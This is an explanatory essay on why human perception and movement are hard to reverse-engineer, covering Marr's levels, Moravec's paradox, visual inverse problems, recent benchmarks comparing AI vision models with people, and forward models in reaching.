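# Why the human brain is hard to reverse-engineer, and how far machine learning is from human cognition

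## Why do skills that people find easy turn out to be hard for machines?

Reverse-engineering means working out how a finished system works, well enough to build something that does the same. Engineers do it to a rival's engine or to a computer chip. Neuroscientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have been trying to do it to the human brain since the middle of the twentieth century. Progress has been slow, partly because of the brain's size and partly because the abilities people most want to copy, such as taking in a room at a glance or picking up a cup, take no noticeable effort. For a long time, hardly anyone suspected how much there was to explain about them.

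### What a full explanation would contain

The best-known answer comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who moved to the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1970s because he believed that the way to learn why a task is difficult is to attempt it. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982), the first chapter of his book *Vision*, uses the example of a supermarket cash register to set out three levels at which one has to understand any device that processes information.

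The top level is the problem the device solves and why it solves that one. A cash register adds because addition meets the conditions people expect of a bill: an empty basket costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting the shopping into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. Multiplication does not meet them, since a single free item would bring the whole bill to zero. The middle level is the procedure and the notation it uses. The register may store prices as decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying whenever a column passes nine, or it may store them in binary and carry sooner. The total is the same either way. The bottom level is the physical parts. A child with a pencil can follow the same right-to-left procedure as the register's transistors, and two computer scientists once used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction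 set, to build a machine that plays tic-tac-toe.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so understanding one is not enough to work out the others. Someone who had catalogued every transistor in the register might still not realise that it was adding. Marr (1982) argued in *Vision* that nobody will understand flight by studying feathers alone, because making sense of feathers requires aerodynamics.

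Researchers have made good progress on a few brain systems at more than one level of analysis. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) describes a group of cells that helps to steer the eyes. The cells receive signals that code how fast the eye is moving, and they have to produce a signal for where it should point. Adding up velocity over time gives the change in position, so the problem is mathematical integration. Theorists worked this out by looking at the eye as well as at the cells. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the network for horizontal movements seems to be in two small clusters in the brainstem. Few of the brain's tasks are this simple, and nobody has an equally precise statement of the problem a person solves in following a conversation.

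### Neurons and their artificial namesakes

For most purposes, the brain's physical parts are neurons, which are signalling cells. A neuron gathers input from other cells, and when the input passes a threshold, it sends a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, along a fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, the contacts through which a neuron makes other cells more or less likely to fire. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. Marr put the ratio of connections to neurons at about ten thousand to one, which would mean somewhat under 1,000 trillion synapses, though lower estimates, nearer 100 trillion, are also common. The computers of his day had roughly as many connections as switching elements. Living wires grow individually and in three dimensions, which makes it easier to have many of them, while engineers had to lay theirs out more or less flat.

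An artificial neural network is a program loosely modelled on the brain and made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength of the connection, adds up the products, puts the sum through a simple fixed function and passes the result on. In symbols, y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's the connection strengths and b an offset. The w's and b's are the network's parameters, and a large network has hundreds of billions of them. A training program sets their values. It gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates for each parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and adjusts it slightly in that direction. It repeats this with the next example, often many millions of times. The programmer supplies the examples and the measure of error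 but doesn't specify how to do the task.

### The paradox

In the first decades of AI, researchers mostly wrote the methods their programs followed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the outcome in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

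In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that groups at MIT and Stanford in the early 1970s attached television cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran programs for logic, geometry and calculus. It came as a shock that the pure reasoning programs performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed altogether.

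In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, compared two programs to show how much more a machine needs for a childish task than for calculus. James Slagle's calculus program of 1961 had about 100 facts built in and earned an A on an MIT exam. Terry Winograd's program of around 1970, which stacked and rearranged children's blocks on request, needed about a thousand. It also needed more kinds of process, which had to interrupt one another. While one part parsed the words "pick up the block", another checked that a block is the sort of thing a hand can pick up. Two programs are too few to measure the difference, but Minsky had other grounds for his view. In the late 1960s, he and his colleague Seymour Papert had set out to build a robot that played with real blocks, and with their students they ended up writing hundreds of small programs.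 Some found the edges of blocks. Others picked out the robot's own hand in the camera image, or used touch to check what the camera had reported. The robot even had to learn not to build with a block that was already holding up the tower. Minsky told the story in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, and concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best."

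### Why asking people does not help

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made a related point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." A person can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to explain how. The economist David Autor applied this idea to computers in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), and called the resulting problem Polanyi's paradox. A conventional program is a list of steps that somebody must know before writing them down, but nobody knows the steps by which they crack an egg on the rim of a bowl or recognise a species of bird from a glimpse.

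A programmer who uses introspection to find the method therefore learns very little, and may conclude that the method is simple. Marr thought this had happened with machine vision. Almost no one in the 1960s realised that it was difficult, which he attributed to people being so good at seeing.

It is less clear why people cannot observe more of their own thinking. Minsky guessed that much of ordinary thinking consists of suppressing bad ideas. In his theory, thousands of what he called censors work at once, too many to attend to, and each has to act before the bad idea reaches awareness, so people cannot notice them through introspection. Even if he was wrong, the repeated failure to write the rules down is enough evidence against programming by introspection.

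Polanyi's paradox limits what people can program, but it does not limit what they can train a machine to do in the same way. In 2014, Autor described machine learning as an attempt to infer, from human examples, the rules that people apply but cannot state. A network trained on labelled photographs can name the bird even though nobody has written down how to do it. However, its success does not make the human method any clearer, and the network's own method, which is spread over millions of parameters, is also obscure.

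### Is evolution the explanation?

Moravec explained the pattern by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and natural selection organised large parts of the brain for the purpose. All humans and most animals have the resulting skill, so no one admires it. Rational thought of the kind used in chess is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Selection has had little time to improve it, so people are not very good at it, and a machine need not be very good to catch up. In *Mind Children* he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". His most striking example was arithmetic. By 1873 William Shanks had spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th unreliable. In 1989 a computer being tested calculated more than a billion digits.

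It is hard to dispute that people are poor at arithmetic by any absolute standard, but the idea that a skill's age determines how hard it is to copy is a conjecture. Autor preferred a different explanation, that the difficulty depends on whether anyone has made the skill's rules explicit. People invented logic and mathematics as formal tools for formal problems, so a programmer can copy out the rules. Perception and movement evolved, and no one ever wrote rules for them.

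The two explanations differ on skills that are both recent and tacit, such as writing a persuasive paragraph, one of Autor's examples. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so if age were what mattered, it should have been automated early. Hand-written programs never got far with it, but trained networks now do it routinely. This favours Autor, although a defender of Moravec could reply that persuasive writing depends on speech and on a sense of what other people think, both of which are far older.

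### Has anyone checked?

In January 2026 *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an article by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in his newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, attacked the whole idea that skills people find easy are hard for machines. According to a 2026 notice of the same title from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he considers the paradox more a statement of AI technologists' values than of fact.

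His first complaint is that nobody has ever tested it. Testing it would mean rating a sample of tasks by how difficult they are for people and for AI, then plotting one rating against the other. He thinks the sampling is the problem, because tasks fall into four groups and AI researchers are interested in only two. The examples here are his.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
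| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; picking hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers routinely solve tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and nobody remarks on it. Tasks that are hard for both attract little serious work because there is almost no progress to report. Soccer, which is easy for people but hard for machines, attracts interest because human players prove it can be done, while web search, where machines have the advantage, does so because it is worth a great deal of money. Anyone who looks only at tasks like these will find that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines, whether or not this holds for tasks in general.

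This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a statistical law and to using it for forecasting. Narayanan points out that people cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until around 2012, when trained networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects. The main scientific ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. He warns that people who count on robotics staying hard could be surprised in the same way.

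The objection does much less to weaken the lesson Minsky and Marr drew from their own failures, that a feeling of ease is no evidence that a task takes little computation. A few clear cases are enough to establish this, and no survey of tasks would overturn it. Narayanan's own table supports it, since tasks that people find easy appear in both columns.

His other main objection concerns reasoning. Moravec had praised programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to rearrange blocks. Narayanan replies that such programs succeed only in closed domains, where someone can specify every rule in advance, and fail quickly outside them. Open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which believers in the paradox list among the hard things, so open-ended reasoning must be hard too. He speculates that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without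 the older abilities underneath it. He judged that AI able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields, including law and scientific research, was "still very much unsolved".

In mathematics, results from autumn 2026 count heavily against that judgement. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and the next day it withdrew three over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

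Narayanan's table puts NP-complete problems among those that will probably stay hard for AI forever. A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of short logical conditions. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT must take exponential time. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and credited an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input. It is still unknown whether a truly fast method exists, so 3-SAT may well keep its place in the table. But the search for a better algorithm was open-ended research, and AI carried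 it out.

Mathematics is a closed domain like chess only in that its results can be checked reliably. Proof-checking software such as Lean can accept or reject every step of a formal proof. But a mathematician has no fixed list of moves and must decide what to define and which intermediate results to aim for. Narayanan had suggested that a lack of such verifiers might be holding AI reasoning back, because no one can give a program instant and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. The autumn results fit that suggestion well, but they are weak evidence about legal work, where his doubts may still hold.

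In 1991 Moravec expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" in about forty years, which now looks a little cautious for mathematics. His claim that abstract thought only seems difficult to us, and is not intrinsically all that difficult, looks less accurate. Small symbolic programs like STRIPS never came close to proving these theorems. The systems that proved them are enormous trained networks, built by the same general method that had earlier taught machines to recognise cats.

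## How much work does the brain do when it sees?

The lens of the eye focuses light from a scene into an image on the retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells at the back. Computer graphics programs calculate an image like this from the positions of the surfaces and lights in a scene. The brain has to do the reverse and work out the scene from the image. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, and it is hard because many different scenes can produce exactly the same image.

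### One brightness, many surfaces

Take a grey patch. The light it sends to the eye, L, is the light falling on it, I, times its reflectance, R, the fraction of light that the surface sends back:

L = R × I

White paper has a reflectance of about 0.9 and soot about 0.05. Suppose a patch sends 60 units of light to the eye, which is its reflectance multiplied by the illumination. The patch could be nearly white (0.8) in dim light (75 units), mid-grey (0.3) in brighter light (200), or almost black (0.06) in full sun (1,000). These cases can't be distinguished from the patch's light alone. A bigger image doesn't help by itself, because each additional point adds one measurement and two unknowns, its reflectance and its illumination.

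The visual system resolves this ambiguity by making assumptions that are usually true, such as that light tends to change gradually across a scene while surfaces change abruptly. If the first patch sends 60 units of light and a neighbouring patch sends 20, and the same light falls on both, the unknown light cancels out and the first patch must reflect three times as much as the second. Edwin Land and John McCann built a theory of colour vision on this idea in 1971. The ratio alone doesn't determine the actual reflectances, because 0.9 and 0.3 fit as well as 0.6 and 0.2. If the visual system also assumes that the brightest surface in view is white, with a reflectance of 0.9, then the second patch has a reflectance of 0.3 and the light falling on both is about 67 units.

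Sharp-edged shadows break the rule that light changes gradually, but people still cope with most of them. In 1995 the vision scientist Edward Adelson drew a checkerboard with a cylinder casting a shadow across it. A light square inside the shadow and a dark square outside it are exactly the same grey on the page, yet the one in the shadow looks far lighter, even after you have checked that they match. People misjudge the printed grey but correctly see which square of the board is lighter, which is what matters outside a laboratory.

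Many researchers describe this kind of choice with Bayes' rule:

P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

The probability of a scene, given the image, is proportional to how well the scene would explain the image multiplied by how likely the scene was to begin with. A white patch in dim light and a mid-grey patch in brighter light explain the 60 units equally well, so their relative probability depends only on how likely each was to begin with. If white and grey surfaces are equally common but a cylinder blocks the lamp and makes shade nine times as likely as full light, the odds are nine to one that the patch is white. Researchers disagree about whether neurons do anything like this arithmetic, but information about how likely each scene was to begin with must come from outside the image.

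Depth raises the same difficulty. A one-metre-tall child standing two metres away casts an image as tall as that of a two-metre adult standing four metres away. People tend to assume that light comes from above, so a photograph of a crater can look like a hill when you turn it upside down. They also assume that pebbles are about the same size everywhere, so when the pebbles in a picture get smaller and closer together towards the top, people see ground stretching into the distance.

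### From the eye to the object

Each retina has about 100 million receptors, but its optic nerve has only about a million fibres. At the centre of gaze a receptor may have a fibre to itself, while near the edge hundreds or more share one, so nobody can read this line from the corner of an eye. Many of the retina's output cells compare a small spot with the ring around it and fire most when the two differ, so a blank wall produces few spikes. This comparison also begins to solve the problem of the grey patch, because it makes the signal depend more on the ratio between neighbouring brightnesses than on the strength of the light. Moravec later used the retina to estimate the computing power of the whole brain.

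The signal goes from the eye through a relay in the middle of the brain to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. There, on each side of the brain, well over 100 million neurons work on the input from about a million fibres. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began recording from cats in the late 1950s, found that many of these cells fire only for an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Further along, cells respond to corners, curves and textures. In the lower part of the temporal lobe, some respond to whole objects such as faces, and keep doing so when the face moves or changes size. This tolerance is difficult to achieve because a friend's face almost never casts the same image twice, and the system has to ignore those differences while preserving the much smaller ones between two sisters. Another route runs upwards to the parietal lobe and deals more with where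 things are and how to reach them.

People can categorise a natural scene within about 150 milliseconds. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes this figure from a 1996 experiment by Simon Thorpe and colleagues, who flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked whether there was an animal in them. By 150 milliseconds, electrical activity on the scalp differed between pictures with and without an animal, though people took longer to press a button in response. If the signal crosses about ten layers of cells in that time, each layer has some 15 milliseconds, enough for a neuron to fire once or twice. A computer that did one operation after another at that pace would be far too slow to do this. The brain manages because millions of cells work at the same time. Connections running back from later areas to earlier ones probably refine the result afterwards.

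Vision takes up a large part of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. In macaque monkeys, roughly half of the cortex is mainly visual. In people, the usual estimate is about a quarter, or closer to a third if it includes regions that combine vision with other senses.

### Ten bits a second

Very little of what enters the eye affects what a person deliberately does. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) tried to measure how little in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Their example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Other skills give similar figures. *Explaining ‘the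 largest unexplained number in brain science’*, The Transmitter's interview with the two researchers, mentions Tommy Cherry, a teenager who solved a Rubik's Cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds in 2023. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. That makes 5 bits a second over the whole attempt and somewhat more over the seconds he spent studying the cube.

Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, 100 million times the information rate of human behavior. They regard this ratio as largely unexplained, and ask why a person can do only one thing at a time when the nerves leading into the brain handle thousands of items in parallel.

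Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in how much information a brain can send out, estimated the rate for posture alone at about 465 bits a second, based on 14 joint groups with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second (14 × log₂10 × 10).

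The two figures measure different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that Zheng and Meister count only the uncertainty a person removes about the outcome of a task. Hitting a different key counts because it changes the text, but hitting the same key harder does not. Most of the 465 bits would not count under that rule, and the figure is too high anyway because joints do not move independently. The original comparison also treats typing and vision differently. The typist's rate allows for the predictability of English, but the billion is closer to what the receptors could carry, even though neighbouring receptors usually receive almost the same light. If typing were treated the same way, as a free choice among about 30 keys, its rate would rise to about 50 bits a second. None of these corrections comes close to closing the gap, since a billion bits a second is about two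 million times even the 465 figure.

The estimate is not a limit on how much the brain computes. Finding a friend in a crowded station may end in a decision worth only a few bits, such as which way to walk, but the visual system has to process the whole crowd to reach it.

### A summer's work

In July 1966 Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote a plan for the Summer Vision Project, in which students would build a large part of a visual system that summer. By the end of July, their program was supposed to separate balls, bricks and cylinders from a plain background. In August the students would move on to cluttered backgrounds and to cigarette packets, tools and cups, and the finished program would name the objects. Real progress on the later goals took about half a century.

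For most of that time researchers designed the steps themselves, usually starting with edges. The basic edge detector subtracts each pixel's brightness from its neighbour's. The row 60, 60, 60, 20, 20, 20 gives differences of 0, 0, 40, 0, 0, and the 40 marks an edge. But the subtraction gives 40 whether white paper meets grey card there or a shadow falls across a single sheet. Later detectors handled noise and blur better but did not resolve this ambiguity, and rules for joining edges into objects kept failing on photographs of ordinary rooms.

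Machine vision improved sharply in 2012 at the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to label photographs from 1,000 categories and could make five guesses at each. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered an artificial neural network with eight layers and 60 million parameters. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs for about six days, using two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They had not programmed it to look for edges, but its first layer developed edge detectors much like the ones Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. By 2015 the best networks had error rates below 4%, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised on the same categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog.

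### What machines have matched

By the contest's measure, machines caught up with people at naming the main object in a photograph more than ten years ago. Describing a whole scene took longer. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares people's descriptions with those of successive generations of models. Older systems overlooked objects, misnamed them or invented them. The only significant error left in recent multimodal models (language models that also take in images) is that they sometimes base a description on different parts of the picture than people do. This type of error also has the least effect on how similar the models' descriptions are to people's.

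Basic visual puzzles looked like an exception at the start of 2026. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) used ideas from children's textbooks and tests of visual development to create 388 questions that need hardly any language or knowledge. The tasks include choosing which of several shapes fits a gap, finding where a tangled line ends, counting the blocks in a pile and working out what a folded sheet will look like. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The adults made no mistakes when counting blocks, some of which were hidden behind others, but no model scored above 20.5% on that task.

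The comparison with children rests on much less data. Eighty pupils from one school, 20 each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, took a short version with 20 questions. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the three-year-olds averaged about 40%, the six-year-olds 65% and the twelve-year-olds 88%. Gemini scored about 45%, but a five-point lead over the three-year-olds amounts to one answer on a 20-question test. On a similar test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *KidVis* an average of 95.32 for children aged six or seven and 67.33 for GPT-5, a model from 2025.

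Chen and colleagues attributed the models' mistakes to their reliance on language. In one puzzle, coloured lines led from pieces of rubbish to bins, and Gemini described its route in words ("follow the line to the left") and switched lines at a crossing. A person can follow the curve by eye without describing it. If they are right, models should do much better once they can work on the pixels directly, and the scores from July are consistent with this. Kimi's (2026) announcement of the Chinese model Kimi K3 lists BabyVision results for models that could write and run Python programs, for instance to enlarge part of the image or trace a colour. Claude Fable 5 reached 90.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9%, close to the adults' score. The table has no scores without Python, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tools and how much from better models. The models' method may also be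 quite unlike a child's.

### What they have not matched

The same models do far worse when an answer depends on interpreting an ordinary scene. Guo and colleagues wanted questions that any attentive adult could answer at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones. Their reviewers kept 522 of 3,466 questions, rejecting any that could be answered by enlarging a detail of the picture and any on which people disagreed. Twenty people averaged 93.1%, while the best of the 25 models tested, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Its score fell to 6.6% without the pictures, so it was not just guessing from the wording.

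Several models appear both in that study and in Kimi's table:

| | BabyVision, with Python | Humanity's Sixth Sense, without tools |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 23.5% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, which suggests that the tests have something in common, but models with near-human scores on one test get about a third of the human score on the other. A lack of tools explains only part of this gap. When Guo and colleagues let models crop, enlarge and re-examine the material on 388 of the questions, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 41.2% to 57.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 59.3%.

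Although many of the questions concern people's intentions or what happens next, 53% of the errors were mistakes about things in plain view. Models took one object or person for another, got wrong which way something was facing, or misjudged a size. Another 41% of the errors involved something that the picture only implied, so poor common sense does not seem to explain most of the failures. Models also often treated two things that overlap in the flat image as if they were lined up in space. Tools barely helped with this, and across four combinations of model and tools the number of such errors went from 102 to 101. Enlarging a photograph cannot restore the depth lost when it was taken. People mostly interpret the same flat photographs correctly, so the models probably lack the assumptions about the world that fill in the third dimension.

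*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) isolates one of those assumptions. People judge how steeply a surface slopes away from them partly by how its texture shrinks with distance. Their judgements vary systematically with the pattern, though they do not recover the exact angle. Multimodal (vision-language) models failed at the task.

People and models also differ in speed. The test's designers chose things that people see at once, but GPT-6 Astra wrote nearly 2,900 tokens of reasoning per question, or roughly 2,000 words. More reasoning did not reliably help. On questions about what had happened before the picture was taken, one increase in reasoning effort lowered its score from 64% to 50%.

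These gaps may not last. On the same test, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 23.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. The study came out too early to include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### Do machines make the same mistakes as people?

Two systems can be equally accurate and still work differently, and comparing their errors is one way to detect this. The best-known test uses pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the outline, out of all answers that follow either cue. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of 0.96 for people and 0.60 for OpenCLIP, a widely used network that matches images with text. Imagen, an image generator that researchers had turned into a classifier, scored 0.99.

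The human figure may overstate how much people prefer shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) tested how well people recognise the two cues in these pictures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Someone who cannot tell that a grey smear is elephant skin will go by the outline, whatever their preference. With the clearer pictures the study proposes, agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

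Error consistency avoids this problem by measuring whether two observers fail on the same images more often than chance would have it:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are each right on 80% of images, we would expect them to agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images by chance. The statistic κ is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If they agree on 84% of images, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Wolff and colleagues compared models with people on distorted photographs, which people saw for only 200 milliseconds, and found a κ of 0.28 for OpenCLIP and 0.31 for Imagen.

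Wolff and colleagues explained Imagen's lead by the way it shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Some researchers had taken that lead as a hint that the brain, too, recognises things by generating them. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, it reached 0.37, and its shape bias rose as well. The best amount of blur roughly matched what the human eye and early visual cortex filter out when a picture appears so briefly. Blurring halved the remaining gap between OpenCLIP and the level at which people agree with one another, without any change to the network. The rest of the gap is still unexplained. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) likewise found that one person's mistakes on distorted images predicted another person's better than they predicted those of almost any model.

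A machine can see differently from people without seeing worse. Wolff and colleagues note that models now beat people on some of the distortions, and a system that makes fewer mistakes than people cannot make all the mistakes they make. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) therefore scores a model's similarity to people separately from its skill. In one of its tasks, a model counts the data series in a chart, and to be scored as humanlike it has to start miscounting at about the point where people do.

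## How much work does the brain do when it moves a hand?

When someone reaches for a cup on a crowded table, the brain must turn the cup's position into signals for several dozen muscles and keep adjusting those signals while the arm moves. Physiologists have studied reaching for about a century, and roboticists have tried to copy it for about sixty years, so the main difficulties are well known, though how the brain overcomes them is not.

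### More joints than the task needs

Not counting the fingers, the arm has seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow, one that turns the forearm over and two at the wrist. Placing the palm against a cup at the right angle fixes only six quantities, three for the palm's position and three for its orientation. The remaining degree of freedom is why you can grip a cup on a table and still swing your elbow up and down. Infinitely many arm postures therefore allow the same grasp, and the brain faces a similar choice at every moment of the reach. The fingers and thumb add about twenty more degrees of freedom.

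Muscles give the brain even more choices. A muscle can only pull, so a joint needs at least two, and most have more. Say the elbow needs a turning force of 10 newton-metres to hold up a shopping bag. If the biceps pulls on the forearm 4 centimetres from the joint, 250 newtons is enough (250 × 0.04 = 10). The biceps could also pull with 300 newtons while the triceps, on the other side, pulls back with 100 newtons at 2 centimetres (300 × 0.04 − 100 × 0.02 = 10). The second way uses more energy but makes the arm stiffer, which helps if somebody is about to bump into it.

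The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein ran into this problem in the 1920s, when he filmed experienced workers hitting a chisel with a hammer. The hammer's head followed nearly the same path on every blow, while the angles of the shoulder, elbow and wrist varied much more. The workers could not have been replaying one fixed set of joint movements. When the shoulder strayed, the elbow or wrist compensated. The question of how the nervous system manages so many joints at once is now called Bernstein's problem, or the degrees-of-freedom problem.

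In an influential 2002 answer, Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed that the brain corrects only the deviations that affect the task. The same command never produces quite the same force twice, and the scatter grows roughly in proportion to the force, so every unnecessary correction adds some error. A controller that held each joint to a fixed path would make the hammer less accurate. On this account, the spare degree of freedom is useful because it lets the joints vary without moving the hammer off target. Theorists can calculate the best policy of this kind for a simplified arm, but not for a whole body that is touching things.

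### Late feedback

The brain is late to correct errors in a movement because nerve signals take time to travel, the brain takes time to interpret them, and muscles take time to build up force. Suppose a hand covers the 40 centimetres to a cup in 0.6 seconds, an average of 0.67 metres a second. A smooth reach is fastest at its halfway point, at a little under twice its average speed, so the hand passes that point at about 1.25 metres a second. At that speed it covers the following distances before a correction can begin.

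| Kind of correction | Typical delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex through the spinal cord | 25 milliseconds | 3 cm |
| Fast response to a disturbed limb, through the brain | 60 milliseconds | 7.5 cm |
| Correction based on sight | 120 milliseconds | 15 cm |

Fifteen centimetres is about twice the width of a cup. The spinal reflex is fast, but it can only resist a stretch in a muscle, and it has no information about where the cup is.

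Delay also makes corrections go wrong. Suppose a simple controller measures the hand's position every tenth of a second and moves the hand by the measured error, but each measurement is a tenth of a second old. If the hand starts 10 centimetres short, the first correction puts it on target. The next measurement still shows it 10 centimetres short, so the controller moves it another 10 centimetres and it overshoots. The measurement after that shows the hand on target, so the controller does nothing. The next two measurements show the overshoot, so the controller moves the hand back 10 centimetres twice, which leaves it 10 centimetres short again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

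One way to steady the hand is for the controller to correct only a quarter of the error each time. The hand then settles, but it takes six steps, or 0.6 seconds, to get within a centimetre of the target, which is as long as the whole reach took.

### Predicting the hand

The other solution is to estimate where the hand is now. Engineers call a mechanism that does this a forward model, and most researchers think the brain has something like it. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also keeps a copy. The forward model combines this copy with its latest estimate of the arm's position and speed to predict where the arm will be a moment later. The brain can then base its next command on that prediction instead of waiting for feedback. In the example above, the controller would account for the 10-centimetre correction already under way and would not send a second.

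Predictions drift, so the senses have to correct them when their signals arrive:

new estimate = prediction + K × (sensed position − predicted position)

K is between 0 and 1 and depends on how reliable each source is. If the typical errors are σₚ for the prediction and σₛ for the senses, the best choice is K = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₛ²). Suppose the model predicts that the hand has moved 20 centimetres, give or take 1, but from a glimpse in the corner of the eye it appears to have moved 22, give or take 2. Then K = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the estimate moves to 20.4. The glimpse shows where the hand was a moment ago, so the model still has to add the effects of every command sent since then.

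You can check some of the evidence at home. If you press gently on the side of one eye through the lid, the world seems to jump, because the image moves without a command to the eye muscles that the brain could use to predict the movement. When you look sideways normally, the image moves much further, but the world seems to stay still. Similarly, people who shake a full bottle tighten their fingers as the load rises, but if someone else jerks the bottle, they do so only after a delay.

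Chris Miall and colleagues tested this more directly in 2007 by having people move an arm steadily sideways and then reach for a target. On some trials, they disturbed the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, with a magnetic pulse just before the reach. People's errors on these trials were consistent with aiming from where the hand had been about 138 milliseconds earlier. Without a prediction of the hand's current position, the brain seems to have relied on outdated information.

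### Learning from the errors

A forward model must change with the body, since arms grow, tire and pick up tools. In a 1994 experiment by Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi, people reached while holding the handle of a machine that pushed the hand sideways with a force that grew with the hand's speed. Their paths first bent into hooks, then became nearly straight again over several hundred reaches. When the machine unexpectedly stopped pushing, the paths bent the other way. If people had only stiffened their arms, their paths would have stayed straight without the push, so they must have learned to expect that particular force.

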